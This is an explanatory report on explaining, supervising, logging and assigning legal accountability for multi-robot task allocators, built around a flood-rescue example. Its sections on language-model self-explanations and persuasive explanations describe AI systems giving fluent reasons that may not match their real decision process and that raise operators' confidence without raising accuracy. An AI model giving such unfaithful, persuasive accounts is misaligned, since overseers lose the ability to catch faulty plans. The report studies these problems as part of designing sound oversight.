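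When each robot runs its own policy, as in the boat fleet that Lin and colleagues trained, the order of tasks can vary from mission to mission. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) therefore separates conditions that must hold from those that may matter. For example, if a user asks why two robots don't complete task C when only task A is done, the generated explanation might be that task B "may need to be completed".

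Twenty people took part in a study of the summaries, and another 21 in a study of the answers. With the new summaries, participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate chart for each robot. However, they rated the new summaries higher for completeness but not for understanding, satisfaction or trust. In the second study, the new answers improved scores for all three kinds of question and earned higher ratings. For the "why not" questions, participants had to predict what the robots would do on a new map, which is a better test of understanding than a rating.

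The method has trouble when robots act very independently. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the software found no conditions that had to hold and 153 that might, too many for an operator to use. In a rescue simulation with nine robots, all 100 recorded missions followed different patterns, so choosing a "most frequent" plan would have been arbitrary.

"Must" also describes only what happened in the recorded missions. Suppose the boat never goes to the clinic until the drone has finished at the levee. The boat may be waiting for the drone, or the drone may simply finish first because the levee is the quickest job. To find out, testers would have to delay the drone and see whether the boat waits.

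An explanation that a robot "can't" do a task needs the same caution. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) describes software that takes a sequence of tasks from a user and checks whether a learned policy could carry it out. If not, it explains why, within seconds for teams of up to nine robots. But a sequence can be infeasible under the policy even though the robots could easily do it. The head of the flood rescue needs to know whether the obstacle is the robots' abilities or the policy. If the drone can't reach the school, she has to change her plan, but if the policy just never sends it there, she can order it to go.

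#### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree, the series of yes-or-no tests that Farooq and Iqbal used to verify a drone team, can also serve as an explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, train a tree to copy a policy's choices. They then have a language model describe the tests that led to each decision in ordinary sentences.

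They tried this on a simulated search for victims, in which a medic treated people and an engineer removed rubble. The engineer sometimes followed a Rescue strategy, clearing rubble as soon as it found some, and sometimes a Search strategy, exploring every room first. The cases were hard when both strategies led to the same move.

Without the tree, the language model tended to describe the robots as following the Rescue strategy, the one a sensible person might expect. When they were searching instead, it identified the strategy in none of the 20 hard cases. With the tree, it identified the strategy in 90% of them, but named the robot's immediate goal correctly in only 35%. An allocator's explainer could easily make the same mistake. If the drone goes to the levee only because it usually does, a language model may write that it went because the levee protects the town.

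Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict a robot's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and the researchers found no significant difference between the tree-based explanations and a human expert's. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, but the researchers could check their accuracy only because they had written the robots' policies by hand and knew the real reasons. With a neural network trained on thousands of missions, researchers usually don't have known reasons to check an explanation against.

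Participants also marked statements they thought were false, but their marks had no significant relation to which explanations contained false statements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle this, since its 95% interval is compatible with no ability or with quite a lot. In interviews, though, some people admitted liking explanations that didn't match the robot's strategy, because the explanations could have been true of another robot.

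The tree can also misrepresent the policy. Suppose that in training, the boat nearest the school was nearly always the one that had been idle longest. The network may have learned to choose the boat that had been idle longest, and the tree to choose the nearest one. They would agree in almost every test, but the tree would give the wrong reason every time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that their explanations describe the real decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose. That seems right for predicting a robot's next move, but it is less convincing when someone has to repair the policy after an accident.

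### Explanations in a language model's own words

A language model that assigns tasks can also immediately write a fluent explanation of its choice, but researchers have often measured something other than whether the explanation is true.

*Trust Through Transparency* (2025) surveyed 30 people who watched a mobile robot explain how it was navigating. When the robot gave explanations, their reported trust rose by 16.7% and their reported understanding by 23.3%. The paper gives an overall preference score of 76.7%, but its formula and figures produce 83.3%. Either way, people liked the explanations, though they might have liked false ones too.

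*Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) sorted 610 explanations from a model that decided when robots should step into a group conversation. Most concerned progress, balanced participation or fairness. The researchers did not test whether users could understand the explanations, nor did they link the explanations to how well the conversations went. The study shows which reasons the model tends to give, but the model may have acted on other reasons.

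The most relevant test measures whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then predicted how the model would answer a slightly different question. They did this first without the model's explanation and then with it.

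| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

People became much more confident but barely more accurate. Some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the question a second time. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Persuasive but irrelevant explanations did harm, and some people abandoned a correct prediction after seeing one. The questions were about general knowledge, so the numbers may not apply to robots. Even so, an operator who has become much more confident but barely more accurate is poorly suited to approve a rescue plan.

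In a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations made people more accurate at evaluating its plans but had little effect on how much they trusted it. Trust depended mostly on whether the plans were correct. A commander should want roughly these effects from an explanation.

### Telling a persuasive explanation from a true one

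A persuasive explanation makes the commander more willing to accept a plan, but a faithful one reports what really caused the choice, which should sometimes make her less willing. For example, if the policy picked the boat only because it came first in a list, she should know that and look for a better reason before she agrees.

People can also be persuaded without an explanation. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people shared a task with a robot. When they could use voice commands to influence who did what, all of them recognised that their commands had an effect. When the division of work depended on task constraints and the distance from hand to object, only 31% identified those causes. One participant still preferred the second arrangement and trusted that the robot was improving the teamwork,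 though they did not understand how.

#### A test for persuasion

Testers can give two groups of trained operators the same ten sound plans and ten faulty ones, and show explanations to one group only. Suppose these are the average numbers of plans they approve:

| | Sound plans approved | Faulty plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 5 |
| Explanation A | 10 | 7 |
| Explanation B | 9 | 2 |

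Explanation A persuades people to approve a plan regardless of its quality, while Explanation B helps them tell good plans from bad ones, though people approve fewer plans overall. A developer who measured only trust or satisfaction might well choose A.

A third group could receive explanations taken from other decisions, or empty ones like those in the negotiation study. If these raise approvals as much as the real explanations do, something other than the content is persuading people.

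#### A test for the real cause

Testers check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the choice changes. Suppose the software gives this explanation: "The boat is going to the school because the drone is needed at the levee." This sounds right, and the comparison of plans seems to support it, since the longest delay is at the levee if the drone goes to the school.

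Without the levee on the list, the best plan sends the boat to the school and the drone to the clinic, for a total of 27 minutes. The best plan with the drone at the school takes 28 minutes. The boat still goes to the school, so the levee can't be the whole reason.

A better explanation is that the drone saves more time over the boat at the clinic or the levee than at the school. The boat takes 2 minutes longer than the drone to reach the school, 5 minutes longer to reach the clinic and 18 minutes longer to reach the levee.

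Testers can check this explanation by putting all three sites back on the list. The plan that sends the boat to the school then takes 30 minutes plus the boat's travel time, and the best plan that sends the drone there takes 50 minutes. An allocator that minimises the total should therefore send the boat if it can reach the school in less than 20 minutes, and the drone if the boat would take longer.

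Testers can give a learned policy the same situation with boat travel times of 15, 19, 21 and 25 minutes. If it switches to the drone at around 20, travel time is probably the reason for its choice. If it still sends the boat when the time is raised to 40 minutes, the travel-time explanation is false, and the policy may have learned to send boats to schools instead.

The testers should also change something the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as the order of the robots in the data. If that changes the choice, the explanation has left out a cause. They need to keep the changes realistic, because a policy may behave oddly in situations unlike those it was trained on. They can't dismiss a reason just because the choice stays the same without it, since two reasons may each be enough to produce that choice.

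Few commanders could run such tests during a flood, but testers can run thousands beforehand on the kinds of explanation the system produces. If explanations about travel time pass and those about the condition of the levee fail, the developers can remove the second kind. The commander would then get fewer reasons but could trust the remaining ones more.

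## What commanders see during a mission and what is recorded

Once the robots have left the depot, the operator depends on her screen, so it has to help her catch a bad assignment while she can still stop it. A faithful explanation doesn't help if she opens it after the boat has turned, or if she has to find it among forty others. If she misses a bad assignment, investigators will need a record of what the allocator did and what she could see at the time.

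### Three levels of information

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In 2014, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory built the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which describes what software should show people for each step. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the model's levels as what the system is trying to do, why it is doing it, and what should happen as a result. The third level includes the chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast.

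Six minutes into the flood mission, the operator's screen might show this:

| Level | On the screen |
|---|---|
| 1. What the system is doing | Boat to the school, ground vehicle to the clinic, drone to the levee. All links working. The boat's position is 4 seconds old. |
| 2. Why | The boat can carry people and the drone can't. Sending the drone to the school would also add 8 minutes of travel in total. |
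| 3. What it expects | The boat arrives in 6 minutes, probably between 5 and 10. There is a 15% chance that the medicine misses its 20-minute limit. |

The third level is the most useful for deciding whether to step in, but it is the easiest to get wrong. Testers can check the forecasts against past missions. If the display gave each of 100 deliveries a 15% chance of being late and 40 were late, the operator should not rely on its forecasts.

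Operators can misread even a progress figure. Archibald and colleagues estimate a drone's progress by counting the steps in its plan, so a drone that has reached the third of four steps is counted as 75% done, even if the last step takes longest. If that step fails and the drone switches to a longer plan, the figure drops to 40%. An operator who doesn't know the figure counts steps may take 75% to mean the job is nearly over.

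### When reasons helped people catch mistakes

Wright and colleagues tested the second level with RoboLeader, a software agent that plans routes for a group of robots and recommends changes to a human supervisor. Sixty people each supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone, while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages from their command. RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three half-hour missions, six of which were wrong. Participants could catch the errors by reading their messages, which might report that a hazard had cleared.

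The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20 and gave each group a different amount of information:

| Shown with each recommendation | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3.25 |
| The reason | 1.14 |
| The reason and the age of the information behind it | 2.65 |

Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Someone who reads that a hazard report is four hours old still doesn't know whether the hazard is there. In the flood, "the water on this road was rising when last seen, 40 minutes ago" would probably be more useful than the time alone.

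The averages don't show how much participants differed. Eight participants accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of them had received no reasons. Seventeen accepted none, and 15 of them had received reasons.

In a second experiment, participants got information about both their current route and the one RoboLeader recommended. Giving reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted bad advice, and differences between individuals mattered more. Reasons may therefore help most when the operator has few other ways to check a plan. Showing the age of the information again seemed to do harm.

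Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) got a more encouraging result in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a preferred plan and a second choice for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time.

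The results of both experiments support showing reasons, but the errors were fairly easy to catch because participants had information that exposed them. If debris has slowed the boat and nobody has entered the slowdown into the system, the operator may have nothing to compare the plan with. The agents were also wrong about a third of the time, so participants had much more reason to keep checking than an operator whose allocator fails once in 200 assignments.

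The evidence on time is less clear than the evidence on accuracy. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people who accepted a wrong recommendation took 6.1 seconds on average if they were given the reason for it and 8.0 seconds if they were not. Wright and colleagues suggest that the faster group may have thought less before agreeing. But these times are weak evidence, because only 11 and 18 people contributed to the averages, and the reported overall average for the same decisions is lower than both the average for right answers and the average for wrong answers.

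### When information raised confidence but not scores

Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 18 people work in pairs to move six objects with nine real robots. Each pair played four eight-minute games, one with no information from the robots and three with a tablet that showed labels on the robots, panels at the edge of the screen, or both. People reported understanding their partner's intentions and the progress of the task better with the information. Their trust ratings also differed between displays, but their game scores did not differ significantly.

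The same thing happened when Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, moved the game into a simulator that people controlled over the internet. The 14 participants who compared the displays rated the combined one highest on every measure of trust, but scored about the same with all four displays. Another 14 compared ways of communicating and preferred having both a voice channel and a shared display, but again their scores did not differ significantly.

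The information may still have helped. Both research teams suspect that practice hid any benefit, because pairs improved from one game to the next. In the simulator, most pairs also finished before time ran out, which left little room for a better display to raise their scores. But the games don't show that people were right to trust the robots more, because nobody had planted faulty plans for them to catch.

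The information on a display also has to arrive on time. In a pilot study for the remote game, 20 people each worked alone with gaps of up to 2.5 seconds between screen updates. The researchers judged gaps of up to half a second comfortable and gaps of two seconds or more hard to use. An operator who supervises an allocator can probably tolerate longer gaps than one who uses robots to push boxes, but she still needs to know how old the information is. Predicting where the robots will be may help. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which people controlled a swarm with delayed information. When the display predicted each robot's position 20 seconds ahead, they did as well as people with no delay.

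### What supervision costs the operator

Someone still has to watch an allocator, even though it is meant to reduce the operator's work. In the earliest RoboLeader study (*Roboleader*, 2010), Chen, Barnes and Qu found that the number of robots affected people's ratings of their workload. Wright and colleagues report that RoboLeader shortened the missions in that study but did not help people detect more targets.

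Estimates of how many vehicles one person can manage vary. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (Chan, 2017) cites four or five, even with a lot of automation, while Taranta and colleagues cite eight to twelve.

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) put 28 people in charge of four or eight simulated drones after a tornado in Houston. The participants had to find survivors and deliver supplies, and survivors in critical need died if supplies didn't arrive within two minutes. The software suggested flight paths, and the quality of its suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could inspect each path first or click "accept" without looking, which made the software pick one of the suggestions at random.

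Operators found and supplied survivors less successfully in the eight-drone missions. Those missions covered almost twice the area, but the area per drone was about the same, so the extra demand on the operator is a plausible cause. An operator with eight drones has more reason to accept suggestions without reading them and less time to recover from a bad one.

### Automation bias and the weakness of a veto

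In this field, complacency means relying on imperfect automation without checking it enough. It is most likely when people are doing several jobs at once. Automation bias is complacency in decision-making, when someone accepts a wrong recommendation that the available evidence contradicts. Wright and colleagues name inexperience, heavy workload and consistently reliable systems as causes.

Reliability is an awkward item on that list because nobody wants a less reliable allocator. If one assignment in 1,000 is faulty and an operator reviews 100 a night, she encounters a faulty one about every ten nights. On the other nights, checking seems like a waste of time. Boredom is also a problem. Wright and colleagues had to dismiss three participants who fell asleep during sessions that lasted only a few hours.

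An operator's veto is a limited safeguard. The software announces an assignment and carries it out unless she objects within a set time, so her silence counts as consent whether she agreed with the plan, was reading something else, or was asleep.

Suppose the allocator announces an assignment every 5 seconds, and the operator has 30 seconds to veto each one but needs 20 seconds to read it. She can read a quarter of them, and the rest go ahead unread. If she stops 40% of the faulty assignments she reads, like the commander in the earlier example of 20 test plans, she stops 10% of all the faulty ones. Doubling the veto time to a minute doesn't help, because she still reads three assignments a minute while twelve arrive. A learned policy can decide in milliseconds, so the allocator can always issue assignments faster than she can read them.

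Requiring the commander's approval instead would stop assignments she hasn't read from going ahead, but the robots would have to wait while nine more assignments joined the queue every minute. A rescue service could make this work only if it cut the number of decisions that reach her.

### Ways to make supervision manageable

The software could show the operator only assignments that look unusual. Suppose ten of 200 assignments are faulty. A sensitive alert flags nine of the faulty assignments and 57 sound ones, and the operator needs 22 minutes to read them at 20 seconds each. A stricter alert flags six faulty assignments and ten sound ones, which take a little over five minutes to read, but four faulty assignments go unflagged.

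A single reliability figure doesn't show whether a system's alerts are more likely to be false alarms or to miss problems. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) reports an experiment in which people managed four simulated ground robots with a version of RoboLeader that was either 60% or 90% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The type of error affected how well people detected targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. A buyer should therefore ask for both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, measured while operators are also doing the rest of their jobs.

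The order of alerts also matters. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared showing all current alarms at once with showing them one at a time, starting with the quickest to resolve. Handling quick problems first clears more alarms, but a four-minute decision about the school could wait indefinitely if 30-second problems keep arriving. The commander can prevent this by setting a maximum wait or giving the school top priority.

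Grouping robots by task reduces what the operator has to watch. Roundtree and colleagues tested this with four groups of 200 simulated aircraft that searched a city for the best place to move their base. One display showed every aircraft, and the other replaced each group with a summary. People performed better with the summary, and differences in their abilities mattered less. Roundtree and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people did worse with a summary display when they had to guide a swarm to one place while avoiding others.

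However, a summary can hide a robot in trouble. If nine boats reach their sites in 10 minutes and the tenth takes an hour, the average is 15 minutes, which looks fine. The display should therefore show the slowest boat's time beside the average. Grouping robots into a summary suits swarms better than the flood team, which has only three vehicles, all different.

The software can also stop before an important assignment and wait for the operator. This gives her time to think, but not necessarily the information she needs to judge the assignment. In the RoboLeader experiments, the simulation stopped after people acknowledged a recommendation and resumed only when they had decided. When they were shown no reason for the recommendations, they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Stopping for 30 seconds before each of 40 assignments also takes 20 minutes in total. Pauses are best kept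 for choices that are hard to reverse, such as sending the boat over the weir, and the software should show the reason for the assignment and the main alternative.

Finally, the system could hand some decisions back to people to keep them in practice. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes systems that estimate an operator's mental workload from physiological signals and behaviour, then adjust how much help they give. An allocator could return routine choices when the operator has time and take them over when she is busy. That seems sensible for routine work, but it gives the software the most freedom when she is least able to check it, so the limits set by the commander should stay the same whatever the operator's workload.

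Suddenly handing control to a human operator can be worse than not handing it over at all. Suppose a robot boat has stopped and the current will carry it onto a weir in one minute. If the operator needs two minutes to understand why it stopped, she can't make a useful decision in time. The system needs a safe default action for that minute, and the handover has to show her how long she has to decide.

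### What the record needs to contain

Suppose the levee fails after the allocator has called the drone away from it. Investigators will want to know whether the allocator had bad data, followed a bad order or made a poor choice, and whether the operator could have stopped it. They need seven kinds of entry:

| Entry | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Software version | The policy's weights, the limits, the run-time monitor, any language model, and all their settings |
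| Orders | The commander's words, their translation into weights and constraints, the back-brief, and every later change |
| Sensor picture | The data the allocator had, including data that turned out to be wrong |
| Assignments | The one it proposed, the alternatives it scored, and any that the monitor rejected |
| Explanation | The exact text on the screen, and whether the operator opened it |
| Human action | Who approved, changed or vetoed the assignment, or that nobody responded |
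| Times | When each event happened, and when news of it reached the next person or machine |

The times can change how the other entries look. Here is an invented record of the drone's diversion:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:40:05 | The ground vehicle's camera detects water on the clinic road |
| 16:40:50 | The report reaches the allocator after a gap in the radio link |
| 16:40:52 | The allocator proposes moving the drone from the levee to look for another road, and the monitor permits it |
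| 16:40:54 | The proposal appears on the operator's screen with a 10-second veto |
| 16:41:04 | The veto expires and the drone turns |
| 16:41:10 | The operator opens the explanation |
| 16:41:16 | The operator orders the drone back |

Investigators can see from the recorded times that the operator had ten seconds and opened the explanation six seconds too late. They can also see that the longest delay was 45 seconds on the radio link, so making the operator faster might not have been the most useful improvement. Without the times, they would know only that she saw the proposal, read the explanation and objected, which sounds like effective supervision.

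Some common software designs would leave gaps in such a record. Archibald and colleagues point out that the agent language they extended removes a task from its list when the task ends, whether it succeeded or failed, so an investigator couldn't tell whether a box of medicine was delivered or abandoned. Their version marks each task as pending, active, successful or failed. In Patel and colleagues' robot games, if two people moved the same robot, it followed the later command. Recording only that command would hide the disagreement, and the earlier command may have been the better one.

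### Building the recorder in

Engineers find it much easier to plan for a recorder than to add one after an accident. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", or BIRD. The system records data about itself, and a secure pipeline collects the data, stores them and passes them to the people who need them. Testers could then learn from exercises and real missions as well as formal trials, and operators and commanders could use the same data to decide when to rely on the system.

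Porter and colleagues also propose that systems record decisions they are not yet allowed to make. A new allocator might at first assign only levee inspections, but also record which vehicle it would have sent to the school. Testers could compare those choices with what people did and give the allocator more authority if its choices were sound. This is a good way to get evidence from real floods at little risk, although nobody can be certain how an untried assignment would have turned out.

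The buyer has to secure access to all this in the contract. A rescue service that owns the boats but has no right to the allocator's logs may have to ask the manufacturer to investigate itself. Porter and colleagues report that manufacturers' proprietary concerns have made several systems black boxes for testers, even where the design itself was open to inspection.

The most important entries are usually small enough to store easily. If each of three robots sends 200 bytes of status every second, a four-hour mission produces under 9 megabytes. Video at 4 megabits per second produces about 7 gigabytes per robot. The robots could therefore transmit the small records during the mission and keep the video on board. If a drone falls into a river, investigators lose its video but still have its position, battery level and orders up to the last message.

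### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, investigators load the same software, give it the recorded data and check whether it makes the same assignment. If it does, they can change one value at a time to see which ones affect the assignment. For example, if they correct the travel time to the clinic and the drone stays at the levee, the incorrect travel time probably caused the original assignment.

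An exact replay needs more than a copy of the program. Investigators need the starting value, called the seed, if the software draws random numbers, and the message order if it was unusual. Tiny rounding differences between computers can also change the outcome of a close choice. If the policy keeps learning during a mission, the record must include its weights at the moment of the decision, since the version that returns to the depot may make a different choice. If a supplier runs the language model on its own computers and later withdraws it, nobody may be able to replay the translation.

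Even a perfect replay doesn't explain why a learned policy made its choice, and several explanations may fit the same results. Replaying the drone's diversion repeatedly also doesn't show how the policy would act at night, so somebody would have to run that case too.

Replay can't show what the sensors missed, either, such as a crack in the levee that no camera captured. To find out what would have happened if the drone had stayed, investigators have to simulate the rest of the flood, and their answer depends on how accurate the simulator is. The record also leaves out what the operator was thinking. It may show that the explanation was open for six seconds, but not whether she was reading it or looking at another screen. Investigators should interview her soon, preferably before she sees the replay, because hindsight can change what she remembers.

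### Protecting the record

After a bad accident, the manufacturer, the operator and the commander may each have a reason to wish that one line of the record were different. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data almost certainly produces a different code. If *e*ₙ is the newest entry and *H* is the hash function, the recorder calculates

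*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Each entry's code depends on the previous entry's code. If somebody later changes the recorded time of the operator's objection from 16:41:16 to 16:41:00, the codes for that entry and every later one will no longer match.

A person who controls the whole record could alter it and recalculate every code. The recorder should therefore send the latest code every minute or so to somebody outside the chain of command, such as the coastguard. The coastguard only has to keep the codes and doesn't need to see the mission data. Investigators can compare the codes with the record afterwards, so anyone who wanted to rewrite the record of the drone's diversion would have to alter the coastguard's copy too.

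This protects entries only after the recorder has made them. A faulty sensor can put a false value into the chain, and the codes won't show that it is false. Somebody could also delete entries made since the last code was sent out, so the interval between codes should be short. The service also needs a second copy in another place because codes can't restore lost data.

When the radio fails, each robot has to keep its own chain, and investigators combine the chains later. If the drone's clock runs 15 seconds slow, its record will show it turning at 16:40:49, before the allocator had received the report of water on the road. The recorders should compare clocks whenever they have a link and log the difference. Otherwise, even an unaltered record could make it look as if the drone had left the levee without an order.

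## Who answers for a delegated decision in law and doctrine

Investigators can use a good record to establish who let the drone leave the levee, what she could see at the time and which number was wrong. But who has to answer for the result also depends on the rules being applied, so a senior officer, a criminal court and a patient's lawyer could study the same entries and each pick a different person.

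### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

| Term | Meaning | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The right to make a decision | The allocator may move robots between jobs |
| Responsibility | The duty to get something done | The operator has to watch all three robots |
| Accountability | The duty to explain the result to somebody and accept the consequences | The commander explains to the mayor why the medicine was late |
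| Legal liability | What a court can impose, such as a sentence or damages | The rescue service compensates a patient |

Like the Australian doctrine, US Navy Regulations let a commanding officer delegate authority but not accountability. The officer may delegate authority for "the execution of details", but this "shall in no way relieve" the officer of continued responsibility for the whole command.

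Sources use the word "responsibility" differently. The Navy uses it for what the table calls accountability, while Hepworth and colleagues write that mission command "delegates responsibility". Both can be true when a lieutenant takes on the duty of getting his platoon across the river and his captain keeps hers for the whole operation.

When a commander delegates a decision to a person, that person answers for it. A lieutenant who chooses a bad crossing answers to the captain, who answers to the colonel. An allocator has the authority to move the boat, but no one can demote it, cross-examine it or make it pay damages, so delegating to it adds no one who answers for the decision. The commander can still seek answers from the people who built, tested and approved it, though most of them probably work outside her chain of command.

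A person can be accountable without having committed a crime or even made a mistake. A navy may remove a captain whose ship ran aground while he was asleep, although no court would convict him.

### Command responsibility

Criminal courts need more than that. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, deals with commanders in Article 28. A military commander is criminally responsible for what others did if the prosecution proves that:

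1. forces under her effective control committed a crime that the Court can try, such as a war crime
2. she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to
3. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or stop it, or to report it to the authorities who could prosecute
4. the crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

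A captain who hears that one of her platoons is shooting prisoners and does nothing can go to prison, even if she didn't order the shootings or take part in them. For a civilian superior, the prosecution has to prove more about knowledge. It must show that the superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

The third condition depends on what the commander could do. The Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for crimes his militia committed in the Central African Republic, but its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority found, among other things, that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country.

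If an allocator replaces the platoon, the test hardly applies. The Court can try only natural persons, and the crimes in its statute generally require intent and knowledge. An allocator that sends an armed drone to a school has no intent, so it hasn't committed a crime that the commander could have failed to prevent or report to a prosecutor. The knowledge condition is also hard to apply. She may know that the allocator chooses the wrong task in one mission out of a hundred, but that is far less specific than knowing that it will hit a school on a particular night.

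Judges could try to extend Article 28 to cover machines. This has some merit, since a commander can switch off an allocator more easily than she can restrain a frightened platoon. But the Statute forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would surely argue that this rule also applies to Article 28.

Command responsibility still covers the people who work with an autonomous system. If an operator deliberately sends armed drones to a hospital and the commander finds out and does nothing, Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies as it would if the operator had used a mortar.

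### Liability without a guilty subordinate

A commander who uses an allocator to attack civilians on purpose commits the crime herself, so prosecutors don't need Article 28 to convict her. Carelessness is harder to prosecute. Unless a crime has its own rule, the Rome Statute requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow "in the ordinary course of events". A commander who accepts a 5% chance that the allocator will strike an ambulance probably doesn't meet that standard.

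National military law can reach further. The US military justice code punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so an officer who skipped a test she had a duty to run could face a court martial even if nobody was harmed.

**The state.** Under the international law of state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and other organs, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An injured state must show that the conduct broke an international obligation, but it doesn't have to find a guilty individual. This closes much of the gap that Article 28 leaves, because a state can't escape responsibility on the grounds that software chose the target. But these claims are usually between governments, and the family of someone killed may have no court where they can bring one.

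**The supplier.** A person harmed by a faulty product can often sue its maker, but military suppliers in the United States have an unusually strong defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned, the Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This defence might protect a firm that built an allocator exactly as ordered, but probably not one that delivered a wrong speed, because its product didn't match the order.

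### American and British military rules

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the best-known military rule on autonomy, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". GovCon Wire's *DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* also highlights this requirement. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and a human doesn't have to approve each shot. The people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

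How the directive treats an allocator depends on what its robots carry and who selects the targets.

| What the allocator directs | Under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Unarmed boats searching for survivors | Not covered |
| Armed drones, against targets that an operator has selected | A semi-autonomous weapon, exempt from senior review if it can't select targets itself |
| Armed drones that select their own targets | An autonomous weapon, which needs senior review before development and again before fielding, with some exemptions |

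Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* describes the senior review as an addition to the testing and oversight that the department requires for every weapon. So the dispute over who picked the targets in January's video of drones striking three simulated tanks matters legally. The system may belong in the second row if a human marked the tanks, as Auterion said, but it belongs in the third if the leader drone picked them.

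The 2023 version may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hurried rewrite and asked what the department would do if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for a narrower revision. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

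NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described the present. But if that future arrives, the human's job will be monitoring, and people often miss errors when they monitor.

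#### Rules that cover unarmed systems too

The Pentagon's "Accelerated Mission Software" instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, applies whether or not a robot carries a weapon. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers remain fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code they generate or modify with AI. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* adds that programmes must plan testing early, assess the risks of third-party components, and write contracts that give the department enough data rights to maintain its software. Those data rights should help a commander who needs the allocator's logs after an accident.

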